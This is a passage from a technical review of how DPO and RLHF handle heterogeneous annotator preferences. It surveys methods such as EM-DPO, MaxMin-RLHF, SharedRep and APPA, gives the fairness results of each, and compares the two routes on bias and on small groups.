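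The method also needs a lot of memory and computing time. Memory use grows in proportion to the number of types, and computing time grows at least as fast. Combining the policies took about an hour of preparation and then 15 minutes for each of 20 rounds, on eight H100 processors. Shirali and colleagues object that expectation-maximisation adds a lot of complexity without a guarantee. Chidambaram and colleagues acknowledge that it is sensitive to its starting point and that real preferences probably vary continuously instead of falling into types. To choose the number of types, developers need a validation set with detailed preferences from a small but diverse group of people, so they still need some information about annotators.

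### Three options can reveal types that two options hide

If each person makes only one choice between two answers, no method can identify the types of annotator, however many people take part. Chidambaram and colleagues prove this with a population in which half prefer one answer by some gap and the other half prefer the alternative by the same gap. The pooled choice rate is then exactly 50%, because $\sigma(z) + \sigma(-z) = 1$. This holds for every pair of answers and any strength of preference, so the data are the same as those from a population with no preferences.

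Asking people to pick their favourite of three answers can distinguish a divided population from an indifferent one when two-way comparisons can't. Suppose half the population gives three answers rewards of 3, 0 and −3, and the other half gives them −3, 0 and 3. In two-way comparisons, each answer wins half the time, as it would if everyone were indifferent. In a three-way choice, the second answer wins less than 5% of the time and the others about 48% each, whereas an indifferent population would pick each answer a third of the time.

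This example reflects a general econometric theorem that Fox and colleagues proved in 2012. With three or more options, a single choice from each of infinitely many people determines the whole distribution of tastes. The theorem assumes that a person's reward is a weighted sum of known features of the answer, such as relevance and style, and that only the weights differ between people. It also requires that the features vary enough, that the options shown don't depend on the person's tastes, and that extreme tastes are rare enough. Many choices between two options per person would also work, but the number needed grows with the number of weights, which is very large for a realistic reward model.

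The theorem also assumes unlimited data. If only a tiny share of the population holds strong opinions, three-way choices also look almost random, and developers need many of them to detect the difference from chance.

DPO needs only a small change to use three-way choices. The probability of picking an answer becomes proportional to $e$ to the power of its implicit reward, and the term $Z(x)$ cancels as before. Chidambaram and colleagues tried this on simulated personalities, two of which had exactly opposite tastes. Each simulated person made one choice between short phrases. The table shows accuracy in per cent:

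| | Personality 1 | Personality 2, opposite of 1 | Personality 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 53.2 | 51.2 | 66.6 |
| EM-DPO, two options | 51.5 | 55.0 | 65.1 |
| EM-DPO, three options | 58.4 | 58.4 | 63.4 |
| DPO with the true labels | 76.0 | 77.3 | 71.0 |

Offering three options instead of two improved results for the two opposite personalities, as the theory predicts. The other methods had done little better than guessing for them. But the results were still far worse than with true labels, and those for the third personality fell slightly. Some of the gain may come from having more data, since choosing one phrase out of three gives two comparisons instead of one.

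### The same disagreement can have different causes

These methods assume that disagreement reflects different preferences. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, ask whether the data can show that much. They distinguish disagreement that persists between people from random variation in each person's choices, and from cases in which people have no preference but the form makes them pick an answer. All three can produce an even split:

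| | Two people disagree | One person gives two different answers when asked twice | People would decline to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers between the answers | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half always pick 1 and half always pick 2 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |

If every annotator wavers between the answers, developers can average out the noise. If the annotators fall into two camps, developers may want to personalise the answers, and if nobody has a preference, developers should ask a better question. However, Saravanan and colleagues prove that anonymous forced choices show only the overall balance between the answers, so no analysis of such data can reliably tell these three cases apart.

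Two changes to data collection fix this within their model. Asking some people the same question twice measures the persistent part. If $D_{\text{diff}}$ is how often two people disagree and $D_{\text{same}}$ is how often one person gives two different answers, then

$$D_{\text{diff}} - D_{\text{same}} = \frac{\tau}{2}$$

where $\tau$ is the amount of persistent disagreement, from 0 to 1. Allowing people to abstain measures how many have no preference. Developers need both to tell all three cases apart. Unlike most of the earlier results, these don't depend on the Bradley–Terry model.

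Asking each person the same question twice would distinguish the two populations at the start of this section. Two people would disagree 48.5% of the time in either population, but one person asked twice would give different answers 48.5% of the time in the uniform population and only 31.6% in the mixed one. Developers would then know that there were different camps, but not which answer was better on average. That depends on how often minority members pick answer 1, which they rarely do. If the minority's reward gap were 3 instead of 6, they would pick it about once in 21 comparisons instead of once in 400, and answer 1 would be better on average.

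The repeats have to be independent. People who remember their first answer may give it again, which would make disagreement look more persistent than it is. Even a correct $\tau$ doesn't show whether people have different values or understood the instructions differently. Saravanan and colleagues tested their results only on synthetic data built to match the theory.

Their guarantee also requires many labels. In their simulation, the amounts of disagreement and abstention were at least 0.13 away from the thresholds for choosing a response. At that distance, guaranteeing the right response for one pair of answers with 95% confidence would take about 36,000 single judgments, plus about 9,100 people judging the pair twice. This is a worst-case bound, and the simulation used far fewer judgments, but preference datasets often have only one label per pair, so developers would have to pool the estimates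 over many similar pairs.

### Group labels cost money and privacy

The easiest improvement is to store a random identifier for the annotator with each choice, which is enough for the variance correction and for EM-DPO. Few public datasets include such identifiers. MultiPref does, and Ferrara and colleagues used it for their test on length. After they removed ties, it had 30,847 judgments on 10,461 pairs by 227 people, or about 136 judgments per person. Four people judged each pair, so if there were more than four groups, no pair could have a label from every group.

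Group labels cost more because small groups are hard to recruit. If a group makes up 2% of the population, a developer recruiting at random needs about 5,000 annotators to find 100 of its members. Having every group label every pair also multiplies the cost of labelling by the number of groups, and the smallest groups have to label as many pairs as the largest.

People often have good reason to keep private the group memberships that matter most for fairness. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, lets organisations process information about ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, health or sexual orientation only under specific exceptions, such as explicit consent. Annotators may refuse to disclose their group, and if those who refuse differ from those who answer, the labels will misrepresent the group.

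But leaving out the labels doesn't fully protect annotators' privacy. EM-DPO calculates how likely each person is to belong to each type, and when the questions are about politics or religion, the types may closely match the groups that people declined to disclose. Even if a random identifier replaces a person's name, a long list of choices linked to it can reveal a lot about them. Developers can reduce the risk by linking only two choices per person, which is all the variance correction needs, or by deleting the identifiers after training.

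## What do separate reward models make possible?

Separate reward models keep each group's preferences apart until developers decide how to combine them. In the 80/20 example, the models would recover the majority's gap of 1 and the minority's gap of 6, so their average would correctly favour answer 2. Ordinary DPO pools the choices first, which favours answer 1. The best argument for keeping reward models is that developers can still see how strongly each group feels when they choose the trade-off.

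*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) first proves a limit on how well a single reward model can serve a minority with distinctive preferences. It then fits one reward model per group and trains the policy for whichever group the policy currently serves worst.

### A lower bound on the harm from one reward

With unlimited data, fitting a reward to pooled choices pushes its predictions towards the average of the groups' choice rates. The further a group's rate is from this average, the worse the reward predicts that group's choices. In the 80/20 example, the majority picks answer 1 in 73.1% of comparisons, the minority in 0.2% and the pooled population in 58.5%. The pooled rate is wrong by 58 percentage points for the minority and by 15 for the majority. With two groups, each group's error is the difference between the two groups' rates multiplied by the other group's share,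 which here gives 0.729 × 0.8 for the minority and 0.729 × 0.2 for the majority.

An error in choice rates implies an error in rewards, because the logistic curve is never steeper than 0.25. To be wrong by 0.583 about how often the minority picks an answer, the pooled reward gap must be wrong by at least 2.3. (It is actually wrong by 6.3.) Chakraborty and colleagues state this for rewards that are weighted sums of fixed features:

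$$\|\phi - \phi_u\| \;\ge\; \frac{\epsilon\,(1-s_u)}{4D}$$

Here $\phi$ contains the weights of the pooled reward and $\phi_u$ those of group $u$'s own reward. The group's share of the choices is $s_u$, and $D$ limits the size of the features. With two groups, $\epsilon$ is the distance between their choice rates. With more, $\epsilon$ measures how much further group $u$ lies from some other group than any of the remaining groups does, so the bound is useful only for a group that stands out from the rest.

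The last step converts the error in rewards into a loss for the group. Chakraborty and colleagues compare the group's average reward, minus the KL penalty, under its own best policy and under the pooled one. In the 80/20 example with β at 0.1, the minority loses about 5.8. Their general lower bound on this loss is too high, because the proof squares the error in rewards but not the factor $\epsilon(1-s_u)$. That factor is at most 1, so the corrected bound is smaller, though still above zero.

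The theorem is a lower bound on how much a group loses when developers pool its choices with everyone else's, although it is called an impossibility result. The bound also applies to DPO's implicit reward, because the proof doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. It uses the pooled fit and the formula linking a reward to its best policy, and DPO uses both.

The theorem also does not show that a single policy must ignore the minority. MaxMin-RLHF produces one policy for everybody too, and that policy falls short of each group's ideal whenever the ideals differ.

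### Clustering annotators and training for the worst-served group

If developers know each annotator's group, they can fit the reward models straight away. If they know only which choices came from the same person, Chakraborty and colleagues sort the annotators with expectation-maximisation. They choose the number of groups, start with one reward model for each, and repeat two steps:

1. Assign each annotator to the reward model that makes all of that person's recorded choices most likely.
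2. Refit each reward model to the choices of the annotators assigned to it.

EM-DPO is similar, but it trains policies instead of reward models and lets an annotator belong partly to several types, whereas here each person belongs to exactly one group in each round.

At each step of the reinforcement learning that follows, the policy writes answers, every group's reward model scores them, and the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average score. It then makes one PPO update using that group's reward model and the usual KL penalty. If another group has the lowest average at the next step, the update uses that group's model instead.

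Which group counts as worst served depends on where each reward model's zero point is set, and that choice is arbitrary. This is why Shirali and colleagues' theorem rules out this goal. In the 80/20 example, if each group's less-liked answer scores zero, the policy that is best for the worst-served group gives answer 1 about 86% of the time. If each group's favourite scores zero instead, the policy gives answer 2 about 86% of the time. Developers therefore have to put the reward models on a common scale before comparing them.

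### The experiments used GPT-4 as annotator and judge

In a first test with the small model GPT-2, 80% of simulated annotators wanted film reviews to be positive and 20% wanted them to be short. Training with a single reward produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. The two preferences are compatible, so the policy could satisfy both groups.

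The larger test used Tulu 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, and three pairs of groups with opposing preferences. GPT-4 simulated the annotators, following a one-sentence instruction for each group. In the first pair, one group wanted answers a primary school pupil could easily understand, and the other wanted answers only a PhD student in the field could follow. The clustering sorted every annotator correctly after four rounds, although real groups would rarely be so distinct.

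Chakraborty and colleagues then fitted a single reward model to the first pair of groups and varied the ratio between them. The table shows how often it ranked held-out pairs correctly, in per cent. The last column is the overall accuracy that a developer would see on test data with the same mix of groups as the training data:

| Majority to minority | Majority | Minority | Overall, same mix |
|---|---|---|---|
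| 1:1 | 66.8 | 70.4 | 68.6 |
| 2:1 | 72.8 | 48.8 | 64.8 |
| 6:1 | 72.4 | 45.2 | 68.5 |
| 10:1 | 71.6 | 42.0 | 68.9 |

Most of the drop in accuracy for the minority occurs by a ratio of 2:1, where the reward model already does slightly worse than guessing for that group. Yet overall accuracy is as high at 10:1 as at 1:1, so a developer who didn't measure accuracy separately for each group would not notice the drop.

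Next they trained policies and had GPT-4 compare their answers with those of the original Tulu 2, judging by each group's instruction. These are the win rates in per cent:

| | Simple | Expert | Concise | Informative | Friendly | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5 | 60.0 | 54.5 | 56.0 | 57.8 | 55.6 |
| Single reward, 1:1 | 56.0 | 52.0 | 53.7 | 54.0 | 55.9 | 52.6 |
| Single reward, 10:1 | 55.1 | 45.1 | 54.0 | 46.0 | 56.0 | 45.0 |

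The second group in each pair is the minority. With a single reward model at a 10:1 ratio, all three minorities liked the trained model less than the original. MaxMin-RLHF kept every group above 50%.

But the test used only 50 prompts. If each prompt gives one win or loss, the standard error is about 7 percentage points for a win rate near 50%, and about 10 for the difference between two such rates. The 15-point advantage for the expert group is therefore only 1.5 standard errors. Averaged over the three minorities, the advantage over the 10:1 model is 11.8 points, which would be about two standard errors if the three tests were independent, but they weren't fully independent because they used the same prompts. Using the same prompts for both methods may also have made the standard errors smaller than these estimates.

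The choice of baseline matters more. The annotators used for MaxMin-RLHF appear to have been evenly split between the two groups, so the like-for-like comparison is with the single reward model at 1:1. In that comparison, the second group in each pair gains 4.3 points on average, which could easily be chance. The 10:1 comparison combines the benefit of separate reward models with the benefit of balanced data. GPT-4 also judged the answers by the same instructions it had followed as an annotator, so the test measured how highly GPT-4 rates a policy's answers when playing a role, and people who share a taste vary more than that.

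### A small group gets a weak reward model

Separate reward models do not solve the problem of having little data from a minority. If a group supplies 1% of the choices, the statistical error in its reward model is roughly ten times what the full dataset would allow. Strong preferences are especially hard to measure. Minority members in the 80/20 example pick answer 1 about once in 400 comparisons, so there is a 78% chance that 100 of their choices include no vote for answer 1. The average reward depends on the fitted gap, which could then be 4, 6 or 20 according to how developers regularise the reward model and what it has learned from other pairs.

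In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) repeated the film-review experiment with different minority shares and found that MaxMin-RLHF served both groups similarly well only once the minority share reached about 20%. In their alternative, the groups share one layer of the reward model, which is trained on everyone's choices and extracts features such as correctness or brevity. Each group has its own weights for these features. The policy step still optimises for the worst-served group.

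They tested it on film reviews and on school maths problems, with preferences generated by formulas. In the film-review test, the majority wanted short reviews and the minority wanted reviews that were mainly positive but also short. In the maths test, the majority mostly wanted brevity, the minority mostly wanted step-by-step explanations, and both gave some weight to correctness. The table shows the minority's average score, where higher is better:

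| Minority share | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Maths, MaxMin | Maths, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |
| True rewards known | 0.808 | 0.808 | 0.415 | 0.415 |

Sharing features helped on the reviews, where the groups had much in common, whatever the size of the minority. On the maths problems, it helped when the minority made up 10% or less and hurt at 15% or more, presumably because the minority then had enough data for its own reward model. MaxMin-RLHF's maths score fell when the minority grew from 1% to 5%. There is no statistical reason for this, which suggests that results vary a lot between training runs.

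Mukherjee and colleagues also give an error bound that depends on the size of the whole dataset, not the size of the group. This bound can't hold for very small groups, because the weights for a group that supplied no choices would be unknown, however well the shared features fitted everyone else.

*Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026), a preliminary study, also found that reward models fitted to separate groups of annotators matched those groups better, but it did not test whether the language model's answers improved.

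### New answers and new weights without new labels

A reward model can score answers that no annotator has seen, including answers missing from the preference data that DPO can make more likely without anyone noticing. With a reward model for each group, developers can sample such answers during training and estimate what each group would think of them. MaxMin-RLHF chooses which group to optimise for based on the answers the policy currently writes. GR-DPO instead sets each group's weight according to how well the policy ranks that group's recorded pairs.

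Developers can also change the groups' weights without collecting more labels. In the 80/20 example, changing the weights to 0.9 and 0.1 would make the average reward favour answer 1 by 0.3. Developers only have to retrain the policy, and they can see beforehand which pairs would change.

Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, use both advantages. A central server trains the policy with PPO and sends its new answers to the groups. Each group scores them with a small preference predictor and returns only the scores, so its raw preference data never leaves the group. The server keeps a running average $h_g$ of each group's scores, which lie between 0 and 1, and gives the group a weight proportional to

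$$e^{(1-h_g)/0.1}$$

With two groups whose averages are 0.8 and 0.7, the weights are 0.27 and 0.73. The group that is behind gets more influence, but the other group still counts, whereas MaxMin-RLHF would ignore it in that step. Once the groups' scores are nearly equal, the server switches to a plain average. (An earlier study, *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), compared standard ways of combining group scores in a similar setup and introduced another adaptive one.)

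The policy predicted how people would split over the options of a survey question, with one prediction for all groups. On GlobalOpinionQA, training with APPA raised the worst-served country's score from 0.66–0.72 to 0.81–0.84 across three models. APPA also had higher average and worst-group scores on this task than training on either the plain average or the minimum. The results on American demographic groups were more mixed. With the smallest model, training on the minimum gave a higher average score than APPA (0.823 against 0.780). When a Llama model ranked the options, training on the minimum gave a slightly higher worst-group score (0.294 against 0.285), but APPA's average was much higher (0.499 against 0.434).

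The groups' predictors supplied both the training rewards and the test targets, so the experiment shows that the policy learned to score well against the predictors. It would not reveal whether a predictor was wrong about its group. Srewa and colleagues did not compare APPA with any version of DPO.

Groups can also differ in how high their rewards usually are, which distorts reinforcement learning. Group Relative Policy Optimization compares each answer's reward with those of other answers in the same batch. In *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026) instead compare it with past rewards from the same preference group, so that a dominant group's rewards don't set the standard for everyone. They report faster training and higher rewards than with the standard algorithm.

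All these methods depend on good reward models. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025), a comparison of alignment methods, found that the quality of the learned reward model was critical when training on new answers, and that methods using a fixed dataset could compete when no strong reward model was available. A small minority is the group most likely to have a weak reward model. The policy may then learn to write answers that score well with that model but don't please the minority, and the group's reported score would still rise.

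### Relabel the pairs, then run DPO

Developers can use separate reward models without doing any reinforcement learning. Shirali and colleagues suggest this as a practical alternative to their loss for unanimous pairs. The procedure has four steps:

1. Fit a reward model to each group's choices.
2. Score both answers in every pair with every group's model.
3. Average the groups' reward gaps, weighting each group by its size.
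4. Relabel the pairs according to the average gap and run DPO on them.

The arbitrary zero points do no harm here, because they cancel in the reward gaps.

The way they relabel matters, though. Suppose the average gap for a pair is only 0.01. With β at 0.1 and a reference model that gives each answer a probability of one half, the best policy gives the better answer 52.5% of the time. If developers always mark that answer as chosen, DPO sees a unanimous preference and keeps pushing towards 100%. To recover the correct policy, they have to draw the label at random with the probability that the Bradley–Terry model assigns to the average gap, or put that probability into the loss:

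$$-\,q\log\sigma(u) \;-\; (1-q)\log\sigma(-u), \qquad q = \sigma(\text{average gap})$$

The loss is lowest when $u$, the difference between the two answers' implicit rewards, equals the average gap. In the 80/20 example, $q$ is 0.6 for answer 2, and the trained policy gives answer 2 about 98% of the time, as it should.

This approach uses every pair, and with accurate group rewards and enough data it leads to the policy with the highest average reward. Developers have to train and store a reward model for each group, and they still need group labels or a way to infer them. But they can score the whole dataset with one reward model at a time before DPO starts, whereas MaxMin-RLHF needs all the groups' scores throughout training.

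Shirali and colleagues did not test this procedure, but one of their other experiments is relevant. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on chatbot dialogues with three simulated types of user, who preferred long, short or medium-length text. A reward model fitted to the pooled choices matched the true average reward on 89.6% of test pairs, while the implicit reward of a DPO policy trained on the same kind of data matched it on only 67.4%. When they replaced the labels with ones on which all three types had agreed, the figures rose to 93.9% and 71.7%. The explicit reward model was therefore much better at learning the average reward, at least when preferences depended only on length. But the better labels improved DPO by only about four points, so a policy trained on relabelled pairs would probably also learn the average reward poorly.

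For ordinary preferences, DPO works well with labels from a reward model. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) describes a test in which reward models labelled answers to 80,000 prompts for DPO. Qwen 2.5 7B's score on the Arena-Hard benchmark rose from 18.3 to 55.4 with labels from the best reward model, and to 51.9 with labels from GPT-4o.

Reward models can also score new answers. In *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2025), the policy wrote eight answers to each of 20,000 prompts, and a reward model picked the best and worst as a pair for DPO. Its advantage over a rival reward model was larger on these pairs than on answers from other models. Developers could choose pairs this way using averaged group rewards, and repeat the process as the policy changes. This would give DPO some of the benefit of scoring new answers. Neither study involved groups of people.

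Some researchers combine reward models by majority vote instead of averaging them. *BalancedDPO* (2025) does this for image generation. The reward models there measure different qualities on different scales, so the one with the widest range can dominate an average. A vote avoids this problem but discards the strength of each preference, so answer 1 would win again in the 80/20 example.

In a newer approach, people label only some of the pairs. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) directs human labelling towards preferences that a model predicts poorly or that developers consider especially important. An AI model predicts the remaining labels, and DPO trains on both kinds. Using the human labels to correct bias in the predictions left the average result about the same but improved the lowest results. The same correction could help when relabelling with group rewards, because errors in a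 minority's reward model would otherwise pass directly into the new labels.

### Separate DPO policies can replace separate reward models

A DPO policy contains an implicit reward, so developers can keep groups apart by training one policy per group. They can then combine the policies when generating text. Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, build on a formula by Shi and colleagues for the policy that maximises a weighted average of rewards:

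$$\pi(y) \;\propto\; \prod_g \pi_g(y)^{w_g}$$

Here $\pi_g$ is group $g$'s own best policy and $w_g$ is its weight. In the 80/20 example with β at 0.1, the majority's policy gives answer 1 odds of $e^{10}$ and the minority's gives it odds of $e^{-60}$. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the combined odds of answer 1 are $e^{8-12} = e^{-4}$, so the policy gives answer 2 about 98% of the time, the same result as optimising the average reward. This method uses no explicit reward model or reinforcement learning, and the weights can be changed without retraining.

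The formula covers only weighted averages, but a worst-group goal can be met by finding the right weights. If each group's less-liked answer scores zero, weights of 0.883 and 0.117 give answer 1 about 86% of the time, which is the policy MaxMin-RLHF is designed to find. Xiong and Singh find such weights in rounds. They define a target, for example that every reward should reach a certain level, and measure how far the current policy falls short on each reward. The shortfalls determine the weights for the next round, which again optimises an ordinary weighted average. They describe one version that needs no reward models but trains a policy in each round, and another that needs almost no training but uses reward models to measure the shortfalls.

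The method's original setting is slightly different, because it starts from goals such as helpfulness and safety and treats groups as people who weight those goals differently. Applied to groups directly, the method has to run every group's policy for each answer, so generating text for five groups takes about five times as much computation. The formula is exact only for whole answers. A language model writes one token at a time, and multiplying the policies' probabilities token by token gives an approximation.

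## Has either route been shown to be fairer in practice?

No published experiment settles whether DPO or RLHF is fairer in practice. Most fairness studies train models with only one of the two methods. Two teams trained the same models both ways, but they measured only content bias, and neither found that DPO or PPO-based RLHF was clearly less biased. The closest comparison on preference fairness, by Shirali and colleagues, compares a reward model with DPO's implicit reward and doesn't examine the text any trained policy generates.

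### Two teams trained the same models both ways

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) ran the earlier test in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, using three Pythia models and one Llama model, which ranged from 1.4 to 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on the chosen answers in about 100,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, the general dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. They then trained one copy of each fine-tuned model with PPO and another with DPO.

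To measure stereotyping, the researchers gave each model 1,152 biased statements about 24 demographic groups and asked whether it agreed. The bias score, which is the share of "yes" answers, rose from below 0.4 in the original models to above 0.8 after training with either PPO or DPO. Most of the rise came from the supervised fine-tuning that preceded both methods, so the choice between them mattered much less than the fine-tuning. Toxicity hardly changed overall. Fine-tuning raised it slightly because 5.7% of the chosen answers were highly toxic. Preference training then lowered it because 8.6% of the rejected answers were highly toxic.

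The bias score may exaggerate the stereotyping. Li and colleagues suggest that the training made models more inclined to agree with whatever a user claims, and a model that agreed with everything would score 1. Their ethics test supports this reading. It describes 983 wrong actions and asks whether each is wrong, so "yes" is always correct. The share of wrong "no" answers fell from 56.8% to 38.3% after PPO and to 40.3% after DPO. A general drift towards "yes" would improve this result without any better moral judgement, and would also worsen the bias score. To tell whether the models became more biased or just more agreeable, a test would need statements that an unbiased model would agree with.

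The test could also have missed a real difference between the methods. In the preference stage, the learning rate for the two largest models was lower than for the smallest model, by a factor of 50 under DPO and 200 under PPO. The DPO and PPO copies of each large model may have stayed too close to their shared checkpoint to differ much from each other.

Reddy, Yang and Zhai (2026), in *BiasGRPO*, compared three methods on Phi-2, the model that Allam had used. They trained it with IPO, with PPO and with Group Relative Policy Optimization, using four answers to each prompt. Because that algorithm compares the answers with one another, the least biased one gets a positive signal even if all four are biased. Lower toxicity and higher accuracy are better:

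| | Before training | IPO | PPO | Group Relative Policy Optimization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity on BOLD | 0.0293 | 0.0222 | 0.0268 | 0.0140 |
| Toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts | 0.0282 | 0.0234 | 0.0262 | 0.0198 |
| Accuracy on ambiguous BBQ questions | 27.5% | 28.2% | 30.0% | 31.2% |

IPO did better than PPO on toxicity but worse on BBQ, by about 45 of 2,600 questions. Group Relative Policy Optimization did best on all three measures. But every model in the table scored below 33% on BBQ, the score expected from random guessing because each question has three options. When the team repeated the experiment on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, all three methods lowered BBQ accuracy.

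The methods also used different training signals. IPO used about 21,000 pairs of better and worse answers, while the two reinforcement learning methods used only prompts and the scores of a small reward model. That reward model was trained on labels from language models, for sentences taken partly from BBQ itself. When the team switched to a reward model based on human labels, Group Relative Policy Optimization's toxicity on BOLD rose to 0.0219, almost the same as IPO's, although its BBQ accuracy stayed at 31.0%. Its advantage over IPO on toxicity therefore seems to have come largely from the original reward model.

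Writing fresh answers didn't guarantee an advantage either. When Group Relative Policy Optimization used two answers per prompt instead of four, it scored 0.0243 on BOLD and 27.8% on BBQ, slightly worse than IPO on both.

A cleaner comparison would use the same judgments for both routes. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) comes closer by deriving both the DPO pairs and the Group Relative Policy Optimization rewards from people's ratings on a scale. Someone still has to decide which answer wins when raters disagree, so the paper's DPO dataset has five versions, one for each way of resolving disagreements.

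### The length experiment compared rewards, not answers

Shirali and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on simulated choices by three equally common types of user, who preferred long, short or medium-length texts. In the first version of the data, a randomly chosen type labelled each of the 160,800 training pairs. In the second, the team repeatedly drew labels from all three types until the three agreed, and kept that label.

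The table shows how often each learned reward ranked a test pair in the same order as the true average reward of the three types. It gives the average over five runs in per cent, with the lowest and highest run in brackets:

| | Label from one random type | Label on which all types agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 89.6 (85.4–92.3) | 93.9 (92.0–95.3) |
| DPO's implicit reward | 67.4 (65.6–68.8) | 71.7 (66.6–75.2) |

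The reward model's worst run beat DPO's best run by ten points. DPO's gain from better labels ranged from one point to nearly nine across runs.

These figures measure how the models rank existing answers. The team did no reinforcement learning, so nobody knows what a policy trained on the reward model that scored 89.6% would have written. Even when a reward model is right on nine test pairs in ten, training a policy to maximise its score can produce bad answers. A DPO policy with a mediocre implicit reward might still write summaries of an acceptable length.

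The set-up may also have made things harder for DPO than usual. It used a uniform reference model, under which all texts are equally likely, instead of a fine-tuned one. The implicit reward is normally zero for every answer before training, but here it initially reflected how likely each answer was under the base model, and training had to overcome that first. Length is also unusually easy for a reward model to judge, because the model reads the whole text before scoring it.

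Agreed labels are less noisy as well as better balanced between groups, and part of the improvement probably comes from the lower noise. If all three types preferred an answer by a reward gap of 0.5, a single label would match that preference 62% of the time and a unanimous label 82% of the time. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of noise and balance. Agreement with the average also doesn't show how well each type fares.

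### Where the equivalence breaks down

In theory, the two routes have the same best policy. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that this holds for a dataset of any size under three conditions: reward models and policies can express the same set of rewards, that set contains the best policy, and training finds the optimum. A reward model also can't add information, since developers train it on the same choices that DPO uses.

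Yet RLHF usually performs better in practice, so Swamy and colleagues compared the two routes while keeping as much as possible the same. They first trained Pythia models to summarise with ordinary DPO. They then fitted a reward model to the same pairs from the same checkpoint, had the policy write 25 summaries of each text, and trained on new pairs made from the highest- and lowest-scoring summaries, using the same DPO loss and settings. With GPT-4o as judge, the second policy's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher. Since no reinforcement learning algorithm such as PPO was used, the advantage came from combining a reward model with newly generated summaries.

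They then tested several explanations for the gap. Almost tripling the number of prompts used to generate fresh answers barely helped, so more data alone didn't explain it. The gap also remained when all the training summaries came from one model, which counts against the idea that reward models need more varied data.

The remaining explanation is that judging a summary is easier than writing one. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked good summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy. If judging is simpler, developers can train a reward model on fewer choices, and the second stage then only has to find a policy that scores well on that simple model. This predicts that the gap should vanish when writing is no harder than judging, and it did. With two-word summaries the second route gained at most about one point, and when summaries were scored by word overlap with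 a reference summary, it gained nothing.

DPO's implicit reward also generalised less well than an ordinary reward model. It ranked fewer held-out pairs correctly, even though those pairs came from the same dataset as the training pairs, and it was worse at picking the best of several new summaries. Building the reward from token probabilities lowered accuracy, and measuring those probabilities against a reference model lowered it further.

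Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, explain why token probabilities are a harder target. A reward model scores a finished answer, but a policy has to choose each token before it knows how the answer will end. The ideal value of a token therefore depends on what the reference model tends to write next:

$$q(\text{token}) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{next} \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{\,q(\text{next})/\beta}\big]$$

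Suppose an opening word can lead to a good ending with a reward of 1 or a bad one with a reward of 0, and β is 0.1. If the reference model continues to the good ending half the time, the opening word has a value of 0.93. If it does so 1% of the time, the value is 0.54. The reward is equally simple in both cases, but the policy also has to learn how likely the reference model is to reach each ending.

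Real models can't express every reward or every policy, and Shi and colleagues work out which route wins when one of them falls short. The results assume unlimited data and measure average reward minus the KL penalty:

| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model can't |
|---|---|---|
| Policy can express the best policy | Equal | DPO at least as good |
| Policy can't | RLHF at least as good | Either can win |

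Their experiments with GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) mostly followed this pattern. They used a version of DPO that trains on newly generated answers. RLHF did better than DPO when they froze half of the policy's layers, and worse when they trained only the last layers of the reward model.

The case of an accurate reward model and a limited policy is directly relevant to groups, although Shi and colleagues don't discuss this. A policy that isn't given group labels is limited in this sense. In the 80/20 example, RLHF would favour answer 2 if its reward model were given the labels, whereas DPO favours answer 1. If the reward model isn't given them either, RLHF favours answer 1 too.

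### Small groups probably suffer most from the shortage of data

None of these experiments on the gap between the two routes measured results by group, so we can only infer what they mean for small groups. The most likely problem is that DPO needs more data than a reward model does. Shi and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large on between 1,000 and 9,000 pairs, once as a reward model and once with DPO. The fewer pairs they used, the more clearly the reward model outperformed DPO. A group that supplies 1% of a 100,000-pair dataset has 1,000 pairs, the bottom of that range.

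They also prove that a reward model can need fewer preference pairs than DPO on a simple task with two-token answers, where only a few features of an answer matter. If 50 features out of 1,000 matter, the reward model needs roughly a third as many pairs to reach the same error, ignoring constant factors. But the proof applies to a reward model restricted to a small number of features, and ordinary reward training doesn't restrict the model this way.

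Other evidence is less clear. When Swamy and colleagues trained on progressively smaller fractions of their data, the gap between the routes stayed roughly constant. So a small group would probably gain from a reward model, but perhaps no more than a large group would. Both experiments also shrank the whole dataset, so neither tested a small group whose data is mixed with a majority's. In that setting, the model can learn features that both groups care about from the majority's data.

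A group benefits from a reward model only if the model represents that group's preferences. A single reward model fitted to everyone's choices learns the pooled preference more accurately than DPO does, so a policy trained on it will follow the majority more closely. Where groups disagree, as they did in the MaxMin-RLHF experiments, this would leave the minority worse off.

DPO's reliance on a fixed dataset should also hurt small groups. The fewer preference pairs a group has supplied, the more often the policy will give its members answers unlike any in their data. RLHF can score such answers during training, which should help a group if the reward model is reasonably accurate for it, but may do little otherwise.

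Unfairness caused by limited model capacity is harder to attribute to either route. Both normally minimise an average loss over the data, so a model that can't fit everything will tend to fit the common cases first.

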